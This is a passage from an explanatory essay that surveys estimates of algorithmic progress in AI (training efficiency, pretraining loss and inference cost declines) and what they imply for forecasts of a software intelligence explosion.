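In most models of an intelligence explosion, AI systems become more numerous, but people usually imagine them becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the number of copies is what people care about, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. They suggest that measuring output as intelligence might lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. But they add that the returns to intelligence in research might be extremely high, which would effectively raise r.

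Measuring output as intelligence instead of efficiency lowers r and raises c. If intelligence were a compressed scale for efficiency, such as its square root, the two changes would cancel exactly and the forecast would not change. The forecast changes only if smarter systems help research by more or less than the original value of c implies. Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers, and find very little data on the question.

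Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed alone would multiply the workforce by 4,000, which would make c only about 0.6. A c of 2 requires research input to rise a trillion-fold, so it assumes that the gain in capability is worth the remaining factor of 250 million.

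Davidson and Houlden describe that gain as about three times the gap between a median and a top expert at a leading AI company. Each gap would then have to be worth a factor of roughly 600, so one top expert would speed up research as much as 600 median experts working in parallel. That is conceivable if members of large teams mostly hinder one another, but it is a strong assumption. Tadepalli avoids converting capability into copies by modelling capability and efficiency separately.

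### Thresholds in other growth models

The threshold also depends on what else grows with technology. In a whole economy, better technology raises output, and people invest some of that output in machines and buildings, which raise output further. In a simple model, output Y equals A·K^α, where K is capital and the number of workers is fixed. The exponent α, which economists usually put at about a third, is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital.

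Suppose that constant shares of output go to investment and to research. On a steady growth path capital grows as fast as output, so

growth rate of Y = growth rate of A + α × growth rate of Y

Output therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. Research input rises with output, which makes c equal to 1/(1−α), and the condition c·r > 1 becomes

r + α > 1

With α at a third, growth accelerates if r is above 0.67. The estimate of about 0.3 for the US economy is still too low. If machines could do all the work, α would be close to 1, and almost any positive r would be enough. A software intelligence explosion gets no such help, because compute is fixed by definition.

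Other papers keep the threshold at 1 by redefining r. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ/β by the exponent on cognitive labour in research, and they measure software in equivalent copies. Their r of 1.2 therefore includes c and an allowance for compute bottlenecks. Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision includes neither, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

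## Output measured as training compute saved

Epoch AI's r of 1.4 for computer vision, the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's forecast, is based on software progress measured by training efficiency. Researchers estimate training efficiency either by tracking how much compute successive models need to reach a fixed score, or by fitting an equation to many models of different sizes and dates to estimate the average compute saving per year.

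### Fixing a score

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented later open-source models and recorded how much training compute each one needed to match the score of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The lowest requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which they report as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Newer models needed fewer passes through the training images ("epochs") and less arithmetic per image.

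The method needs no statistical model, but it depends on how well AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain, and the doubling time would have been about 18 months. The fixed target had also become easy by 2019, when the best classifiers were far better than AlexNet. The 44-fold figure therefore describes savings on small training runs and may not apply at the frontier.

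### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the second method to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given score every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit for better scores, and found that algorithms had contributed about as much as compute.

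The interval includes 16 months, so the two results for image classification don't contradict each other. But their central estimates are 0.92 and 0.52 log points a year, so for the same research input, the first would give an r 1.8 times as high as the second.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

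L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The constants a, b, p and q come from fitting the equation to real models.

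Ho and colleagues then assume that better algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger and had read more. After Y years of research, a model of size N has an effective size of N·e^(nY), and its dataset has an effective size of D·e^(dY). Substituting these gives

L = E + (a/N^p)·e^(−pnY) + (b/D^q)·e^(−qdY)

Comparing models of different sizes gives p, and comparing models of similar size from different years gives p·n, which can be divided by p to get n. For example, if doubling a model's size cuts its size-related error by 7%, and this error also falls by 7% a year among models of the same size, then a year of research reduces the error as much as one doubling of size.

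Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every

ln 2/(n + d) years

In an invented example, if effective size doubled every 12 months and effective data every 28 months, the compute requirement would halve every 8.4 months. The study's median is also 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In log points, the median is 0.99 a year and the interval is 0.58 to 1.85. The upper estimate of r would therefore be about three times the lower one, even without any uncertainty about research input.

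The estimate uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Ho and colleagues took the results from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. For the main estimate, they kept at most three models per paper so that near-identical models wouldn't make the data look more informative than they were. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

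These results are dated because the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data leave out reinforcement learning, which developers have since used to train models to reason through problems at length. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate analysis estimating that the switch to reasoning models was worth ten times as much pretraining compute, though such models cost far more to run.

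Newer figures are less well documented. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, gives halving times of about 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from the falling price of using models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second is a guess and the third uses a different output metric. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies, which would be a halving every 3.6 months, or 2.3 log points a year.

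### Savings that grow with compute

Using a single halving time means assuming that new algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their equation in which the exponents p and q could change over time or differ between types of model, which would make the saving depend on scale. These versions predicted the left-out models almost as well as the original equation, so the historical data were not enough to tell whether the saving depends on scale.

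Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the gain from a new algorithm depends on the amount of compute used. They describe the gain as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If an old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). When f is constant, the gain is "scale-invariant". When f rises with C, the gain is "scale-dependent", and a benchmark on small models will understate the gain at larger scales.

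Researchers first ran ablations, removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Working with a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, they varied its activation functions, positional encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with a Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold reduction. Some innovations evidently fix the same problem, so multiplying the results of separate studies overstates progress.

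Published estimates for innovations that the experiments didn't cover multiply to a factor of about ten: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Combined with the gains from the tested innovations, this makes a total of about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 290 times as much.

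Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap widened because the Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute rises. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements look scale-invariant.

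*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes scale-dependent progress as an increase in the scaling law's exponent, which makes the slope steeper. If the new algorithm's exponent is 20% larger than the old one's, every tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, even if nobody discovers anything new.

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 recommendation wasted little compute at the scale of the team's experiments and more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using the two scaling laws instead of training new models.

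They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical compute budget of a notable model in 2023. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.)

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of total log gain | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |
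| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for a 1,309-fold gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation. The 22,000 figure may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could lower it about tenfold.

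The 352-fold figure is the least secure number in the table. The fitted data begin at 10^16 FLOP and the extrapolation ends a million times higher, so a small error in either slope becomes a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in each direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. But very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well. Researchers long believed that the optimizer SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. Better settings might likewise close most of the gap between large LSTMs and Transformers. The finding that this gap widens with scale is more secure, because it did so within the range they tested.

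### How the reference model changes the growth rate

When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, their measured growth rate also depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a lab that discovers nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Compared with an LSTM, the lab's efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The growth rate is zero if the reference is an ordinary Transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model is always twice as efficient.

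This is a more serious problem than an arbitrary choice of units, because no rescaling turns zero into 63%. A forecaster who divided each figure by the same growth in research effort would get a positive r from the 63% and an r of zero from the other. The same problem affects any trend measured from a distant starting point. Compute budgets for notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, so a steady rise in efficiency since 2012 could partly reflect that growth. Most of the discoveries behind the table's total also came in one jump, the move to Transformers, which poorly fits methods that assume steady growth.

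### Which saving applies when compute is fixed

A software intelligence explosion holds compute fixed, so if algorithmic gains depend on scale, most of the measured progress might seem not to apply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models the extreme case of this dependence. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A·T, so doubling A helps as much as doubling T. In the extreme case, capability equals min(A, T)·T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, an automated lab could keep improving its algorithms, but its models would not get better until it bought more compute.

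Davidson cites essays from Epoch AI and Forethought that treat scale dependence as a reason to expect less from automated research. Davidson agrees but expects the effect to be small. The historical estimates are too high for forecasting automated research because they include savings that appeared only after an algorithm's discovery, when labs trained larger models. With compute fixed, the algorithm would save only as much as it did when researchers found it.

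None of the totals from Gundlach and colleagues measures that directly. The 2.6-fold remainder is too low, because a lab that already has a large cluster gets the full benefit of a scale-dependent algorithm as soon as it finds one. If a lab had owned 2023's compute in 2012 and spent the next eleven years moving from LSTMs to modern Transformers, its efficiency would have risen 3,360-fold. But at 2017 compute, the Transformer's saving was only about 77-fold, or about 150-fold with mixture of experts included. A 150-fold gain over eleven years is 0.46 log points a year, compared with 0.74 for a 3,360-fold gain, so fixing compute at the 2017 level would lower r by more than a third. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

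Davidson proposes a calculation that an AI company could do with its own data and illustrates it with invented numbers. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a smaller version of the 2026 model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that version, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

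The correction is modest because the company compares each model with last year's algorithms, so only one year of growth in compute can inflate the result. Davidson guesses that companies already measure progress this way. This reply doesn't apply to estimates that follow a trend over a decade, such as the 8.4-month estimate. Even in the invented example, the growth rate falls from 1.20 to 0.92 log points, which would lower r by about a quarter. If the estimate behind Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 had the same bias, the corrected value would be about 0.9.

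*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies instead that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. With fixed compute, they would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement. This is plausible, but nobody has tested how much progress such a search would yield. Gundlach and colleagues warn, however, that a promising algorithm may look useless in small experiments, so a lab short of compute may never discover it.

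### How much of the saving comes from data

The definition of software progress includes better training data, but most of the experiments above hold data constant. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of data from the effect of the recipe for building a model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public dataset, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the models had learned from different data, comparing their loss on a fixed text would have been unfair, so Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

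At the largest scale, six years of better data cut the training compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better models cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the first gain as 3.24 times the second. But efficiency gains multiply, so their shares are better measured in logarithms, and in log terms data contributed about 66% of the total. The combined 44-fold gain is 0.63 log points a year, which means the compute needed halved about every 13 months. Adding the effects of data and models explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

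The 2019 dataset consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Gundlach and colleagues allowed only a factor of three for data, because a large comparison found that most historical web datasets were within that range of one another. The same comparison reported a tenfold gain for its new dataset, which is closer to Patel and Han's result.

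The share for data could be lower in frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model gains a lot from careful data selection because it has little capacity, while a large one can still benefit from worse text. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model by making it train repeatedly on the same text. They also think compute savings understate the value of better model designs, many of which made it possible to train at large scale without the run failing. A design that lets a lab use ten times as much compute, but saves none at a given score, adds nothing to training efficiency. Frontier labs also keep many of their methods secret, so public recipes may miss some of the progress in data or model design.

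The split matters for forecasts because automation may affect the two kinds of improvement differently. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could improve datasets by trying changes and measuring the results. But the supply of human text is limited, and labs can filter it only so far. If AI-written text can't replace it, returns to research on data would fall, though Patel and Han did not test this.

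### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Frontier labs rarely publish enough about their models for outsiders to repeat these calculations. That changed a little in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, and its loss has also fallen over time.

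Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 1.39 if it is 25%. Pretraining loss is the average of this loss over many tokens of text that the model hasn't seen. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so "log-perplexity" and pretraining loss are the same.

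OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) relays the company's figures, which include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

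In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The first line averages over an uneven period. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. It then barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, before falling quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

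### Converting loss into compute saved

Loss can't serve directly as A in the Jones law. It falls as models improve, and it has a floor above zero because nobody can predict every token. A scaling law can turn it into effective compute. In a simple version, L = E + a·C^(−γ), where C is effective compute, E is the floor and γ determines how quickly more compute reduces loss. A fall in loss from L₁ to L₂ is then equivalent to multiplying compute by

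((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

Neither the floor E nor the exponent γ is public for OpenAI's code sample. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments and cite 0.154 from the Chinchilla study, both on other kinds of text. The table uses these two exponents and two guesses for E to convert the fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

| Assumed floor (E) | γ = 0.093 | γ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
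| 0 | 6.9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 134-fold | 19-fold |

The same improvement in loss could thus correspond to 3 times as much compute or more than 100 times as much. A higher loss floor gives a larger multiple because the improvement then removes a larger share of the reducible error. Scale-dependent innovations change γ, so choosing a value for γ also means choosing a reference algorithm.

These multiples include the growth in actual training compute, which must be divided out to isolate software progress. OpenAI did not publish that growth, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. If the later model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the saving from software would be 13-fold in the most favourable case in the table, while in the least favourable case efficiency would have fallen to a third of GPT-4's level.

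The acceleration is less sensitive to these assumptions. Under a scaling law with a fixed exponent, steady exponential growth in effective compute makes loss fall ever more slowly, because each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If the measurements are right and the exponent hasn't changed, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen more than sevenfold.

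### Possible causes of the acceleration

The simplest alternative to faster research as an explanation for the jump is a delayed increase in compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump fits what outsiders already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and spare compute in a few quick steps. The largest training runs take three or four months, which fits the gap of five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra.

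On this account, the research happened at an ordinary pace and only its results came late. An average over the whole period would then be a better guide to returns than either line, and the recent slope would not last once the backlog ran out. The commenter treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Data on the compute used for each model would help test it.

Help from AI is the other obvious candidate explanation for the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met if overall progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is the plausible cause. Based on a METR investigation of the company, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed it. If OpenAI had a similar speedup, AI could explain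 a twofold acceleration but not a sevenfold one, although the threshold concerns overall capabilities, not loss.

If AI models did more of the research in 2026, research input grew faster than the number of staff, so dividing the faster progress by staff growth alone would overstate r. The correct divisor is the growth in all research work, by people and machines, but no public series measures that.

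Some of the acceleration could also be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to Don't Worry About the Vase, the figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token gives a model fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can rise even if it understands the text equally well. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the later fall look more abrupt. Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

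### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements made to a model after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So AI software as a whole made good progress during the nearly flat stretch from 2023 to 2025, even though pretraining improved slowly.

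Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this omission for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on code or on web text gave similar results. Tracking only loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in these models, though the share may differ for closed models.

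Nobody knows the exponent c for this metric either, which is how much each reduction in loss adds to a model's ability to do research. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out about the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including the unknown floor and the difficulty of comparing labs. They add that developers could manipulate the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z could have a high loss and still be extremely capable.

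The sharp change in 2026 also appears in loss but not in capability indices. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens when they work on a problem, according to Techkoll's summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

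## Output measured as the falling cost of running a model

To estimate how many automated researchers a lab could run, a forecaster must first convert savings in training compute. Gains in inference efficiency need very little conversion, because a fixed stock of chips can run more copies of a model that needs less compute to run. Tadepalli compares these gains to population growth among AI researchers. Chan and colleagues think inference efficiency is the measure that corresponds most directly to the size of an automated workforce, and note that estimates of r for AI research have used training efficiency instead.

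Suppose a chip generates 5 million tokens a day and a model uses 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, as Chan and colleagues estimate. The chip then does the work of 10 researchers. A threefold gain in efficiency, whether from cheaper tokens or from models that need fewer of them, raises that to 30.

| | Tokens per chip per day | Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
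| Before the gain | 5 million | 500,000 | 10 |
| After, with cheaper tokens | 15 million | 500,000 | 30 |
| After, with fewer tokens | 5 million | 167,000 | 30 |

The price of a token doesn't reflect gains from using fewer tokens per task, which can be large. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token counts aren't enough either, because one model can use more compute per token than another, so a good measure has to cover the cost of the whole task.

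### Price declines at a fixed score

Developers rarely publish how much compute their models use to answer a question, so researchers infer it from prices. In 2025 Epoch AI picked a score, such as GPT-4's result on GPQA Diamond (a set of PhD-level science questions), and looked for the cheapest model at each date that matched or beat it. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, using GPT-4, to $0.12 by December 2024, using Phi 4. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the prices gives a decline of 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, the declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year (2.2 to 6.8 log points), with a median of 50-fold.

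The fastest of these trends cover short periods. For example, the trend for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond is based on four models released within eight months, over which the price fell 33-fold. That is equivalent to about 260-fold over a full year, but the data don't show that the decline lasted that long.

### Removing hardware and competition

Prices also fall when chips improve or sellers accept smaller profits, and neither counts as software progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects. (Some of the same researchers ran the experiments on Transformers and LSTMs.) They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, taken from archived price lists for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

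ln(cost) = a + b·ln(score/(1 − score)) + g·(date in years)

where g is the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. For the main estimates, they kept only models that improved on earlier ones in score or in cost.

To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. To remove the effect of hardware, they divided the decline by the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys. The table breaks down the decline for GPQA Diamond and a set of math contest problems. The competition row is the decline for all models divided by the decline for open-weight models.

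| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.22-fold | 3.28-fold |

The total differs by a factor of two between the benchmarks, but the part due to algorithms is almost the same. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, costs fell 4.7-fold a year across all models, though the 90% interval includes rising costs. Nearly all the models tested on it were closed, so there is no open-weight estimate.

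The 3.22-fold figure for GPQA Diamond is 1.17 log points a year, slightly above the 0.99 that Ho and colleagues found for training efficiency. But its 90% interval runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold, or 0.43 to 1.91 log points, so r would be more than four times as high at the top of the interval as at the bottom.

The size of the hardware correction is also unclear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source that found performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. They treated this figure as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which means dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 raises the estimate from 3.22-fold to 3.5-fold.

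The choice of models matters much more. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA Diamond score rose by about 18% a year, though the interval also includes a fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimizing for something else, such as speed. Restricting the sample to the best models makes sense for a forecast, because an automated lab would use its most efficient methods. But the restriction also tends to steepen the measured decline, because a new model that costs more than its predecessors stays in the sample only if it scores higher.

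Measurements of energy use, which don't depend on prices, give a lower rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 3.1-fold gain from better models between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. They describe this as similar to their own result, but it is only about 1.8-fold a year, or 0.57 log points.

An earlier forum post by the same team, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues), avoided the need to correct for hardware by comparing mid-2025 prices for old and new open-weight models, all of which ran on current chips. Prices fell 7-fold to 28-fold a year when models were grouped by score, but 3-fold to 4-fold a year in a regression on the same kind of data. Prices for input tokens, which a model reads, fell almost twice as fast as prices for output tokens, which it writes. An AI researcher that reasons at length would therefore benefit less from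 falling prices than the average of the two suggests.

### Why the raw declines are so much larger

On GPQA Diamond, hardware and competition together account for a factor of about 1.65 a year. Epoch AI found a 40-fold decline in the cost of matching GPT-4's score, while Gundlach and colleagues found a 5.3-fold decline for the whole benchmark. Hardware and competition are far too small to explain that gap, so most of it must come from differences in data and method.

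Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They measured the cost of a whole benchmark run, had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and started in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase. The last reason fits poorly with Epoch AI's data, where excluding everything before January 2024 raised the median rate of decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. If the pace did slow, it probably slowed during 2025, after Epoch AI's data end.

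Measuring the cost of the whole run matters mainly for reasoning models, which generate far more tokens per question. Epoch AI left them out because their prices per token would have been misleading. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. The largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold decline. This supports the figures for ordinary models, but labs would probably use reasoning models for research.

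Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins had caused the price declines. Gundlach and colleagues did find signs of competition. The price of mid-level performance on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones. Such a price war can happen only once, because prices cannot stay below costs for long, whereas better algorithms could keep lowering costs.

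The rate at which costs fall also depends on the score. Among all models, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. METR (2026) explains that efficiency has a single growth rate only if each new generation of models cuts the cost of every score by the same proportion. Otherwise the researcher has to choose a score, and the cost is finite only for models that can reach it. High scores are more relevant to automated research, but models have only recently reached them, and the first model to reach a score is unlikely to be the cheapest way to reach it.

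These differences affect estimates of how fast an automated workforce would grow. Chan and colleagues write that, if research were fully automated, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the workforce 100-fold within months or years. They base this on Epoch AI's range, but note that hardware caused part of the decline in cost. A 100-fold increase would take eight months if costs fell 900-fold a year, and about two years if they fell 9-fold a year. At 3.22-fold a year, the rate for algorithms alone, it would take almost four years.

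### Prices in 2026

Newer price data suggest slower declines than Epoch AI's, though none of them hold performance fixed in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, equivalent to declines of 0.63 and 0.45 log points a year. Economy models have become much more capable since 2020, so the cost of a fixed level of performance must have fallen faster than their prices.

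The prices companies pay for tokens have fallen at a similar rate. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms paid fell 41% between March and September, a pace of about 2.9-fold a year. Firms can lower this price by switching to weaker models, so it isn't a pure measure of efficiency. Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price covers all AI use.

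The hardware correction has become harder to apply. Dividing by 1.3 or 1.43 assumes that computing gets cheaper every year, but Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell. If sellers paid more for chips and still charged less for tokens, either their margins shrank or efficiency rose faster than token prices fell.

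### Exchanging training compute for running costs

Developers can also make every use of a model cheaper by spending more upfront on its training. One way is to train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which is called overtraining. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's estimates of how far training and inference compute can be traded for each other before performance suffers. The table converts some of these estimates from powers of ten.

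| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16-fold more | 5-fold less |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained model) | about 10-fold more | about 10-fold less |
| Many attempts, with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000-fold less | 1,000,000-fold more |
| Many attempts, with answers that are expensive to check | 10-fold less | 28-fold more |

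A lab could raise its inference efficiency fivefold without discovering anything, by overtraining a smaller model. A forecaster who tracked only running costs would record this as 1.6 log points of progress, more than a year's worth on the GPQA Diamond trend, even though efficiency measured by training costs would have fallen to a sixteenth of its previous level.

Using open-weight models doesn't remove this effect, because their developers use the same techniques. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation. If developers doubled the training compute of their small models every year just to make them cheaper to run, running costs would fall about 1.5-fold a year for that reason alone, at the exchange rate for overtraining. The remaining progress would be about 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.22-fold, which would lower r by about a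 third. Nobody has measured how much of the actual trend comes from such spending.

With total compute fixed, a lab can gain only so much by using more compute for training to reduce the compute needed to run its model. In Epoch AI's example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running its model. If it uses ten times as much for training to cut the running compute tenfold, its total falls from 101 units to 20. Once the two amounts are equal, shifting the balance further in either direction raises the total. An automated lab that started with a poor balance could therefore make a large one-time gain by correcting it.

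### Combining the two efficiencies

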